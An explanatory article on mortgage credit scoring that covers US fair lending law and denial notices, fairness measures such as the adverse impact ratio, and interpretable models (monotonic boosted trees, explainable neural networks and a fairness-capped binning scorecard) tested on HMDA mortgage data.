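# Fair and Interpretable Mortgage Scoring Models and the Explanation of Credit Denials

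## How mortgage scoring, fairness tests and denial notices work

A mortgage scoring model is a formula that uses the facts in a loan application to estimate how likely the borrower is to default. Lenders have long used simple formulas, but some now use machine learning to fit far more complicated ones to the records of past loans. Whichever model a lender uses, US law prohibits it from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race or sex, and requires it to give applicants it turns down the main reasons for the decision.

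The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which at first covered only discrimination by sex and marital status. Congress amended it in 1976 to cover more grounds and to require lenders to give reasons for credit denials. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* now also lists race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which bars discrimination in housing, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the use of credit bureau reports.

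### From application to score

Suppose an applicant named Dana wants to buy a $300,000 house with a loan of $276,000. Dana earns $6,000 a month before tax, and payments on the new mortgage, a car loan and credit cards would total $2,700 a month. Dana's credit report shows that the oldest account is four years old and that one payment was late last year. The lender turns these facts into the model's inputs, called features: income, the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, here 45%), the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house, here 92%), the length of the credit history, and the number of recent late payments.

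The traditional scoring model is a points scorecard. Its designer divides each feature into bands and assigns points to each, using the repayment records of past borrowers. An applicant might get 65 points for a debt-to-income ratio under 30%, 40 for one between 36% and 43%, and 25 for anything higher. The applicant's score is the sum of the points for all features. Dana's lender requires at least 200 points for approval, and Dana has 158.

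| Feature | Dana's points | Average of applicants at or just above 200 | Dana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Dana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 38 | −2 | 44 | 4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 25 | 42 | 17 | 50 | 25 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 30 | 36 | 6 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 28 | 40 | 12 | 42 | 14 |
| Late payments | 35 | 46 | 11 | 47 | 12 |
| Total | 158 | 202 | 44 | 235 | 77 |

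The points correspond to a probability of default. Suppose past borrowers with 200 points defaulted 5% of the time, and every 40 points lost doubles the odds of default. Dana's estimated chance of default is then just under 10%. Modellers usually work with the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default, because the separate contributions in a scorecard add up on that scale but not as probabilities. The 5% cutoff is a log-odds of −2.94, Dana's is −2.22, and each point lost adds about 0.017. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets up a credit denial in the same way: the model estimates p, the lender denies when p exceeds a threshold, and a higher log-odds means a weaker application.

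A scorecard's table shows how many points each feature earned, so the lender can read the reasons for a denial from it. But the lender needs a standard of comparison to judge whether, for example, 25 points for debt-to-income is low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the agency's official interpretation of Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods. The lender may pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or it may use the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

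The choice of comparison group affects Dana's result slightly. Compared with people who only just passed, Dana falls short most on debt-to-income, length of credit history and late payments. Loan-to-value is well behind, because in this example the people who only just pass also make small down payments. Compared with all applicants, loan-to-value ranks second. A letter with four reasons would list the same four either way. A letter with two would mention a short credit history under the first comparison or a small down payment under the second, and Dana would not see which average the lender had used.

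### Models that do not come with reasons

Gradient-boosted trees, a common machine learning method for data in rows and columns, add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. One tree might divide applicants at a debt-to-income ratio of 43% and then divide only the upper branch again, at a loan-to-value ratio of 90%. The penalty for a high loan-to-value ratio now depends on debt-to-income, and nowhere in the sum of several hundred such trees is there a line that reads "debt-to-income: 25 points". A neural network mixes the features even more thoroughly. It forms weighted sums of the inputs, bends each sum through a nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. The lender can print out every weight and still have nothing to copy into a letter. (A boosted model whose trees each split on a single feature is an exception: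 it is a sum of one-feature functions, and anyone can plot them.)

Interactions between features are a bigger difficulty than long arithmetic, because there may be no single correct answer to how much each feature contributed. Shanklin and colleagues give an example of an application with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available card credit in use) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. If the lender splits the joint effect evenly, as the widely used Shapley value does, history and utilization get 2 each, and a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the listed items. If that figure was a credit bureau's mistake, the applicant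 would have no reason to check it based on the letter.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone also fails when a model applies a penalty if either of two features is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither feature is counted as a reason for the penalty.

With a scorecard or another additive model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so a person can read it directly and it cannot misrepresent the model. With boosted trees or a neural network, the lender has to run a second procedure after the fact, which typically feeds the model altered versions of the application and summarises how the score responds. The resulting explanation can be wrong about the model. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. Faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues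 showed that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

A model that people can read in principle may still be hard to understand in practice. If a scorecard's inputs are the outputs of other models, its table of points will not tell an applicant much. In *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, Chen (2018), a researcher at the bank Capital One, conjectured that people find a directly measured feature, such as salary, easier to grasp than a composite one, such as being in the riskiest 5% according to another model. This seems very likely to be right, though Chen presented it as a hypothesis to test on human subjects.

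### The duty to give reasons

Dana's denial is an adverse action under ECOA, so Dana has a right to reasons. The term also covers revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and refusing to grant credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. If the lender had offered $240,000 instead and Dana had not accepted, Dana would still have had a right to reasons.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the section of Regulation B on notices, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, or 90 days from making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. The lender must write to the applicant, state its decision, identify itself and the federal agency that supervises it, and include a standard paragraph on discrimination. It must also either give the specific reasons for the decision or explain how to get them. If it only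 explains how to get them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them, but that must be the primary applicant if there is an obvious one.

A lender that denies Dana's application must give the principal reasons. It may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the application failed to reach a qualifying score. Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If the denial is based on a score, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of the applicant's car, which is the CFPB's example. However,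 an accurate notice can still tell the applicant very little, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms, including a checklist of common reasons and a letter for denials based on a credit score. A lender must state its actual reason, even if the checklist has a similar one. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it considered. In Dana's case, "excessive obligations in relation to income" fits the debt-to-income ratio well. The closest entry for the loan-to-value ratio is "value or type of collateral not sufficient", but it fits poorly because Dana is borrowing too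 much of the price of a house that has nothing wrong with it. The CFPB mentions "inadequate down payment" as a reason that a lender might need to add to the form, and it would be accurate here.

When a lender combines a score with a human underwriter's judgement, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If Dana had passed the score and an underwriter had then denied the application because of a patchy employment record, the letter would have to cite employment. It could cite the debt-to-income ratio only if the underwriter had also counted that against Dana. If an application falls in a grey band, where the score alone doesn't decide the outcome, and the underwriter then denies it, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic denial, the lender must disclose it. The rules contain no exception for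 models that are too complicated to explain.

The FCRA adds a second set of disclosures because the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the credit bureau and tell Dana about the right to dispute errors in the report and to get a free copy by asking within 60 days. It must also disclose the credit score it used and up to four "key factors" that hurt that score, or up to five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

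People easily confuse the key factors with the principal reasons, but the CFPB is explicit that listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. In a mortgage the two lists can differ considerably. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* excludes from the term "credit score" any mortgage score from an automated underwriting system that also weighs factors such as the loan-to-value ratio, the down payment or the applicant's assets. Dana's key factors might include the late payment and the short history, but they will not include the down payment, however much weight the lender's own model gave it.

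Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the notice. The first is to deter discrimination, since a lender that knows it will have to explain a decision is less likely to discriminate. The second is to educate applicants, who learn where their applications fell short and can improve them or correct mistakes. Chen cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could have led to worse loan terms. Both purposes require accurate reasons, but not necessarily the same ones. To expose discrimination, a notice has to identify what drove the decision. An applicant looking for errors needs to know which item, if corrected, would change the outcome, and the utilization example shows that a list of the largest contributions can omit that item.

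### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, as a scorecard would if it deducted points for being a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without justification. Chen mentions the use of zip codes, which correlate strongly with race, and a minimum loan size, which looks innocuous but could burden some groups more than others.

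Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, describe the steps of a disparate impact claim. The plaintiff uses expert statistics to show that a specific policy disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business necessity. The plaintiff may reply that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative. Searching for such alternatives among possible models has become its own technical field. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on them under ECOA. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026 and that two organisations are challenging the change in court.

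The two prohibitions can conflict. A lender that approves too few Black applicants could close the gap by adding 30 points to every Black applicant's score, but that would be disparate treatment. Lenders usually avoid this by using group membership only when fitting or testing the model, not when calculating an applicant's score.

Fairness tests require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and sex. Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking for this information, so analysts of card or personal loans often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. This makes mortgages unusually well suited to fairness research, although Kumar and colleagues caution that HMDA data alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination.

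### Measuring a gap, and measuring accuracy

Suppose Dana's lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. The most familiar summary is the adverse impact ratio:

AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Here the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, and equal rates would give 1. Many people compare the result with 0.8, a threshold from federal guidelines on hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. Employment regulators use this rule for screening, and it has never defined unlawful lending. A lender at 0.75 may have a sound justification, and one at 0.85 may still lose to a plaintiff with a better alternative.

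The rule's legal standing is now weak even in hiring, the field it was written for. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the hiring guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding the guidelines. The ratio remains arithmetically valid whatever happens to them.

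The adverse impact ratio (AIR) can hide large relative differences in denial rates when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the AIR is 0.98, close to parity, yet members of the second group are twice as likely to be denied. Mortgage studies that report high approval rates deserve a second look for this reason.

The marginal effect is a difference where the AIR is a ratio:

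Marginal effect = approval rate of the protected group − approval rate of the comparison group

In the main example that is −20 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues note that courts usually want a comparison of *qualified* applicants, and that federal agencies have preferred a conditional version, which compares applicants who are similar in the factors that drive creditworthiness. When a fixed model makes the decision, two applicants with identical inputs get identical scores, so an analyst who controls for every input will find a conditional effect of exactly zero, however large the raw gap. The conditional test is good at catching a loan officer who departs from the rules, but its result for a scorecard depends almost entirely on which controls the analyst allows.

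A third measure works on scores and needs no cutoff:

Standardized mean difference = (average score of the protected group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of scores

With averages of 220 and 245 points and a standard deviation of 50, the result is −0.5, or half a standard deviation.

Researchers also use two fairness criteria that depend on whether borrowers repay. A model has equal error rates if it rejects the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group and accepts the same share of those who would default. It is calibrated across groups if people with the same score default equally often regardless of group. When default rates differ between groups, a model that predicts imperfectly cannot fully satisfy both criteria, so a model reported to meet one usually falls short on the other.

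To measure how much accuracy a fairer model loses, most studies use the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two loans with scores of 205 and 240 defaulted, and borrowers repaid three loans with scores of 220, 250 and 270. That makes six pairs of one bad and one good loan. The model ranks five pairs correctly but rates the bad loan at 240 as safer than the good one at 220, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

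The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every applicant's predicted odds of default would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the predicted probabilities could become badly wrong. Two models with the same AUC can also lead to different denials, so a lender can look for one with a smaller gap between groups. Like the error rates, the AUC normally comes from loans that the lender made, because nobody finds out whether a denied applicant such as Dana would have repaid.

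## Constrained models tested on 200,000 US mortgages

A lender that wants a more accurate model than a scorecard can use boosted trees or a neural network and restrict the model's form before fitting it, so that it is easier to explain. In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) tested restricted versions of both on US mortgage data and concluded that the restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly. Three of the four authors worked at H2O.ai, a machine learning software company, and the fourth at BLDS, a consulting firm. Wells Fargo, whose staff first published the restricted neural network, was a customer of both firms and an investor in H2O.ai. The authors state that the bank had no control over the text or the results.

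The data were a random sample of 200,000 loans from the 2018 HMDA records, of which 160,338 were used to fit the models and 39,662 to test them. Ten features described each loan, including the loan-to-value ratio, the debt-to-income ratio, the property value, the loan amount, the borrower's income and the length of any introductory rate period. The models predicted whether the loan was high-priced, meaning that its annual percentage rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above a survey-based estimate for similar loans at the time.

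The study tests models of loan pricing. Every borrower in the sample got a loan, so the results apply to denials only by analogy, since a lender could use the same kinds of model to score applications. The models were also trained to predict what lenders charged, not whether borrowers repaid. Higher accuracy is therefore not always better, because a model that predicted prices perfectly would reproduce any discrimination in what lenders charged in 2018.

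### Monotonic boosted trees

A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as a feature rises. Gill and colleagues required predicted risk never to fall as the debt-to-income or loan-to-value ratio rose, and never to rise with income. Ordinary boosted trees can break these rules. If a few borrowers with debt-to-income ratios around 48% happened to get good rates, the model might score 48% as safer than 45%, and Dana could then improve the score by taking on more credit card debt.

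The constrained prediction is still a sum of trees:

g(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_B(x)

Here x stands for the borrower's features, B is the number of trees, and each T is the value that one tree assigns to the borrower. The sum is a log-odds, which a final step converts to a probability. At each step in growing a tree, the algorithm picks the split that most reduces the error. Under the constraint, it first discards any split on debt-to-income that would give a higher value to the side with less debt. It then takes the midpoint between the two values of the split it accepts. Later debt-to-income splits on the low-debt side must assign values below that midpoint, and those on the high-debt side must assign values at or above it.

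Suppose a tree splits borrowers at a ratio of 43% and assigns −0.2 to those below and +0.4 to those above. The split is allowed because the higher ratio gets the higher value. The midpoint of the two values, +0.1, then becomes the cap for the lower group. The algorithm next tests a split of that group at 36%, with −0.5 below and +0.2 above. The order is right again, but the algorithm rejects the split because +0.2 exceeds the cap. Without the cap, a later split of the upper group could assign +0.15 to borrowers between 43% and 50%. A borrower at 40% would then look riskier than Dana at 45%, even though every split had its values in the right order.

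Because no tree's output falls as the debt-to-income ratio rises, their sum cannot fall either. If a lender's denial letter tells an applicant that their debts are too high, paying some off therefore cannot worsen their score. Gill and colleagues also found that the constraint helped where data were thin, by extending sensible predictions from common values of the two ratios to rare, extreme ones.

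However, the guarantee covers only the constrained features. Gill and colleagues left property value unconstrained and plotted how individual borrowers' predictions changed as it varied. Predicted risk rose with property value on average, but for lower-risk borrowers it sometimes fell or fluctuated. They warn that constraining some features can push an irregular pattern in the data onto the unconstrained ones, making those harder to interpret. Monotonic trees also still contain interactions, so the lender needs a separate method to find the reasons for a score, such as the Shapley values that Gill and colleagues used.

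### Explainable neural networks

An explainable neural network, in the sense that Gill and colleagues use, mixes its inputs only once, at the start, instead of at every layer:

g(x) = μ₀ + Σₖ γₖ nₖ(Σⱼ βₖⱼ xⱼ)

The model contains ten small neural networks, each with its own set of weights. For each network nₖ, the model multiplies every feature xⱼ by a weight βₖⱼ and feeds the sum into the network, which returns a single number. It then multiplies each network's output by another weight γₖ and adds the results to a constant μ₀. Since each network has one input and one output, anyone can plot it as a curve. A penalty during fitting pushes most of the weights towards zero, so that each curve ideally depends on only one or a few features.

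Gill and colleagues first checked this on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the true formula. One of the small networks isolated a feature whose true effect was quadratic and roughly reproduced that shape. On the mortgage data, seven of the ten small networks had substantial weights. One depended almost entirely on income, and its curve is as easy to read as a column of a scorecard. Another combined the loan-to-value ratio with two features describing the introductory rate period, a combination that a borrower would probably find hard to understand.

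So this is not a strictly additive model, with one function per feature, unless every small network draws on a single feature. It also doesn't guarantee that a feature always moves the score in the same direction, because the curves can take any shape that fits the data. The models also proved highly sensitive to their random starting weights, which is awkward for a lender because two fits to the same loans might produce different curves and, presumably, different reasons for the same applicant.

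### What the restrictions cost

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | High-priced loans caught | Other loans correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.828 | 79.5% | 63.4% | 81.3% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 0.814 | 76.5% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Neural network | 0.871 | 86.5% | 62.4% | 89.1% |
| Explainable neural network | 0.868 | 86.9% | 59.4% | 89.8% |

The AUC measures how well a model ranks high-priced loans above ordinary ones. The monotonic constraint reduced it by 0.014 and the restricted network structure by 0.003. Gill and colleagues put the average losses across eight measures of fit at about 3.5% and 1%. Accuracy is a poor way to compare these models because the last two columns imply that only roughly a tenth of the loans were high-priced. Classifying every loan as ordinary would therefore be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four models.

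The choice between trees and networks mattered more than either restriction, since the ordinary network beat the ordinary trees by 0.043. Gill and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the data preparation, which turned categories and missing values into numbers to suit the networks. But they also report that boosted trees fitted to the unprepared data did even worse, with an AUC of about 0.81, so this explanation looks doubtful.

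One dataset cannot settle whether monotonicity is cheap in general. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, fitted boosted trees with and without constraints to five public credit datasets, using three popular software libraries and the same training cases and tuning options for both versions. Koklev defined the price of monotonicity as the percentage of the AUC that the constraint removes:

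Price = (AUC without constraint − AUC with constraint) ÷ AUC without constraint × 100%

Koklev also measured the change in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. This matters to a lender that sets prices from predicted probabilities, which the AUC does not check. These are the averages over the three libraries:

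| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC lost | Brier score worsened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (peer-to-peer loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

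The constraints barely reduced performance on the two large datasets. Performance fell most on the Polish dataset, which has 41 constrained features and only a few thousand companies, and the predicted probabilities worsened much more than the ranking. The German results are too noisy to support firm conclusions because only 300 cases were available for testing. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained features relative to the number of cases may determine how much performance is lost.

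On this scale, the mortgage trees in Gill and colleagues' study lost 1.7% of their AUC, more than expected for models trained on 160,000 loans, possibly because they predicted prices, while Koklev's models predicted some kind of financial failure. Default risk very plausibly rises with the loan-to-value ratio for every type of loan, but prices may not. Gill and colleagues suspect that the ratio affected prices differently depending on whether the loan had an introductory rate, and that the constraint suppressed this difference. None of Koklev's datasets contains mortgages, so I can only guess how much AUC the constraints would remove from a model of mortgage default. I would guess well under 1% for a large lender with a modest number of constrained features.

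The small loss of AUC also depends on setting the constraints in the right direction. When Koklev deliberately reversed them, the average loss in one of the libraries rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on the Give Me Some Credit dataset reached 21.2%. Koklev therefore advises leaving a feature unconstrained if the direction of its effect is unclear, and gives age as an example.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, objects to measuring the accuracy lost to a constraint by comparison with an unconstrained model. If a lender would never use a score that can fall as debt rises, the unconstrained model's accuracy is irrelevant, and the useful comparison is between models that all obey the constraint. This is right for such a lender, but Tan acknowledges that strict monotonicity is a commitment and not a regulatory mandate, and a lender still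 deciding whether to adopt it needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. Tan's standard would also exclude the explainable neural network, which does not guarantee the direction in which the score moves. A lender that insisted on monotonicity would have to choose the trees, with an AUC of 0.814, over the network, with an AUC of 0.868.

Other HMDA studies suggest that the accuracy a lender gives up for a readable model depends heavily on which model it picks. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) predicted approvals in the 2018 data. A decision tree with only eight end points had an AUC of 0.750, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, had an AUC of 0.752. An explainable boosting machine, which uses boosting to fit an additive model, had an AUC of 0.800. Its curves for income, property value, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income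 ratio were mostly monotonic even without constraints, which suggests that constraining them would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The curves also showed abrupt drops in the odds of approval at loan-to-value ratios of 80% and 100%, and at a debt-to-income ratio of around 50%.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, found a similar gap in 446,902 New York applications from 2017. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.679 in predicting denials, against 0.736 for boosted trees. That difference of 0.057 is four times the loss from imposing monotonicity on Gill and colleagues' trees. Most of the loss seems to come from forcing each feature to have a linear effect, which readability does not require. A traditional scorecard can capture nonlinear effects because it assigns separate points to each band of a feature.

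### The racial gap in the readable models

Gill and colleagues next checked their two restricted models for disparities. They counted a predicted probability of 0.20 or less as the favourable outcome, and compared 2,608 Black borrowers with 28,361 white borrowers, and 8,301 women with 13,166 men. In the table, a false alarm is a borrower the model flagged as high-priced but who paid an ordinary rate.

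| Measure | Trees: Black vs white | Network: Black vs white | Trees: women vs men | Network: women vs men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Marginal effect (percentage points) | −18.3 | −21.4 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Standardized mean difference in predicted risk | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| False alarm rate, protected group | 31.5% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| False alarm rate, comparison group | 15.0% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 13.1% |

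For Black borrowers, the AIR is below the 0.8 rule of thumb in both models. The figures for the monotonic trees imply that about 63% of Black borrowers got the favourable prediction, compared with 82% of white borrowers. The gaps between women and men are much smaller, and the authors thought them unlikely to prompt further review.

An interpretable model can still have a large racial gap, because a monotonic constraint governs how the score responds to debt or income and places no limit on the difference between groups. If one group tends to make smaller down payments, a model in which risk rises with the loan-to-value ratio will give that group worse scores. A lender that wants a smaller gap has to constrain the disparity directly or look for a different model.

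Which of the two models looks fairer can also depend on the measure. The network raised fewer false alarms about Black borrowers than the trees did, but its improvement was proportionally larger for white borrowers, so the ratio of the Black false alarm rate to the white one rose from 2.10 with the trees to 2.45 with the network. A Black borrower concerned about false alarms would be better off with the network, while a regulator comparing ratios would favour the trees. Gill and colleagues ask whether improvements within a group should count as well as the gap between groups.

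They did not report the same tests for the unconstrained models, so we cannot tell from the results whether the constraints widened the racial gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

Atif and Giudici tested four models for a different kind of disparity, asking whether prediction errors had the same distribution in two racial groups. They rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions for all four, from a simple logistic regression to a more complex random forest, boosted trees and neural network. None of the models used race as an input, but all of them used the minority population of the applicant's neighbourhood. The random forest had the smallest disparity and logistic regression the largest. This ranking is unreliable, though, because they gave denials extra weight when fitting the forest but not the regression, and that alone changes the size of the errors.

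### What public HMDA data leave out

Researchers keep using HMDA records because of their number and detail. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, puts the total at about 200 million records, with applicants' self-reported race, ethnicity and sex. According to *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), HMDA is the only standardised, public national source with both applicants' finances and lenders' recorded reasons for denials.

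The public HMDA files give the type of credit score the lender used, but not the score itself or whether the borrower repaid. The type of score was still among the features that contributed most to some extreme predictions by Wei and colleagues' additive model. Lenders report more than the CFPB publishes. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) describes 2.07 million HMDA applications from 2018, apparently with credit scores, which suggests access to the fuller records.

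In the appendix to *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), a regression of late-payment risk explained substantially more of the variation when it included the missing score. Of the five features on Dana's scorecard, public HMDA data include only income and the two ratios. The reasons produced by a model fitted to these data could therefore never include the short credit history or the late payment, which are two of Dana's three largest shortfalls compared with applicants who only just passed.

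Leaving out credit scores also makes the racial gaps hard to interpret. If lenders charged more to people with low scores, a model without the scores would pick up part of that effect through related features, such as a small down payment. A lender using that model would then overcharge people with small down payments and excellent credit. The AIR of 0.743 applies to the model Gill and colleagues built, and a lender's full model might have a larger or smaller gap. The loss of accuracy from the constraints is uncertain for a similar reason. A real lender may have dozens of credit bureau features to constrain, which could increase the loss according to Koklev, although a large lender would also have many more loans to learn from.

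Without repayment records, researchers have to predict lenders' decisions, and the results depend on which decision they choose. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) reports that lenders approved 89.8% of white applicants and 76.7% of Black applicants for home purchase loans in 2019. The resulting AIR of 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold that both pricing models fell below, yet Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be turned down. Neither figure measures how many applicants were good credit risks.

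One way to fill the gap is to use repayment records from Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders on a large scale. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* trains a model on Fannie Mae loans to predict late payment, then applies it to HMDA applicants. The model can use only the features that both datasets share, so it again leaves out the credit score.

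## A fairness constraint inside an additive scoring model

A lender can try to narrow a racial gap like the one in Gill and colleagues' models by changing the training data, the fitting procedure, or the cutoff.

The easiest method is to move the cutoff, for example by approving white applicants at 200 points and Black applicants at 180. But the lender would then need each applicant's race to make the decision, and *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) notes that disparate treatment law can prohibit this. It does in lending, since lowering the cutoff by 20 points for Black applicants is the same as adding 20 points to their scores. Cutoffs tuned to equalise outcomes at one approval threshold may also fail to do so at another, as Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook point out in *FINDR* (2026), and lenders change their thresholds as their funds and appetite for risk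 change.

Changing the data avoids this. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique called massaging. An analyst fits an ordinary model, finds the members of the disadvantaged group who had bad outcomes but received the best scores, and relabels their outcomes as good. The analyst does the reverse for the other group, until both groups have the same share of good outcomes. For a lender, however, this would mean recording some defaults as repayments, and a model fitted to those records would misstate the probability of default.

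When fitting the model, a lender can set a hard limit on disparity, maximising accuracy subject to disparity ≤ ε, or add a penalty, minimising error + λ × disparity. With a limit, the lender chooses how much disparity to allow, and the fit shows how much accuracy is lost. The penalty instead requires the lender to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a given reduction in disparity, and the disparity that remains is known only after fitting. Repeating the fit with different values of ε or λ traces out an accuracy-fairness frontier, the best accuracy available at each level of disparity. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) compared such methods on widely used financial datasets and found that they balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary models did.

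### Merging bins under a cap

*Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) presents LDA-XGB1, an additive model with a hard limit built in. Wells Fargo, which employed one of the authors, helped fund the work.

The method starts with boosted trees that each split the data only once. Some might split debt-to-income at 36%, others at 43% or 50%, and together the split points divide the feature into bins. An optimiser then merges neighbouring bins, keeping as much information as possible about the outcome while capping the information about race. A logistic regression then gives each remaining bin its own coefficient. The result is a points scorecard, on which the lender can also impose monotonic constraints.

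Pangia and colleagues measure information with a statistic that credit modellers have long used, the information value:

IV = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all defaulters who fall in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of all repayers. A bin adds nothing to the IV if the two shares are equal and a lot if they are very different. By the usual rule of thumb, a feature with an IV below 0.02 is useless for prediction, one between 0.1 and 0.3 is moderately useful, and one above 0.3 is highly predictive.

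The same formula can measure how much a feature reveals about race, with Black and white borrowers in place of defaulters and repayers. For each feature, the optimiser solves:

maximise IV(default) over all ways of merging neighbouring bins, subject to IV(race) ≤ ε

Suppose the trees have produced four debt-to-income bins, and a lender's past borrowers fall into them like this:

| Debt-to-income ratio | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Share of Black borrowers | Share of white borrowers |
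|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36% | 20% | 48% | 30% | 47% |
| 36–43% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 26% |
| 43–50% | 20% | 18% | 40% | 16% |
| Over 50% | 35% | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The 43–50% bin is strongly associated with race but only weakly with default. It contributes (0.40 − 0.16) × ln(0.40 / 0.16) = 0.220 to the race IV and (0.20 − 0.18) × ln(0.20 / 0.18) = 0.002 to the default IV. If the optimiser merges it with the 36–43% bin, the new bin holds 55% of Black borrowers and 42% of white borrowers, and contributes 0.035 to the race IV, compared with 0.280 for the two separate bins.

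| Bins merged | IV for default | IV for race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.369 |
| Everything under 43% | 0.491 | 0.368 |
| 36–50% | 0.599 | 0.124 |
| Everything over 43% | 0.444 | 0.336 |
| Everything under 50% | 0.441 | 0.014 |
| Everything over 36% | 0.366 | 0.124 |

With a cap of 0.15, the optimiser merges the two middle bins, which removes two thirds of the information about race and almost none of the information about default. With a cap of 0.10, that solution is no longer allowed. The best remaining choice puts everyone under 50% in one bin, and the default IV drops by about a quarter. (The table omits two options, merging the bins into two pairs or all into one, which never win at these caps.)

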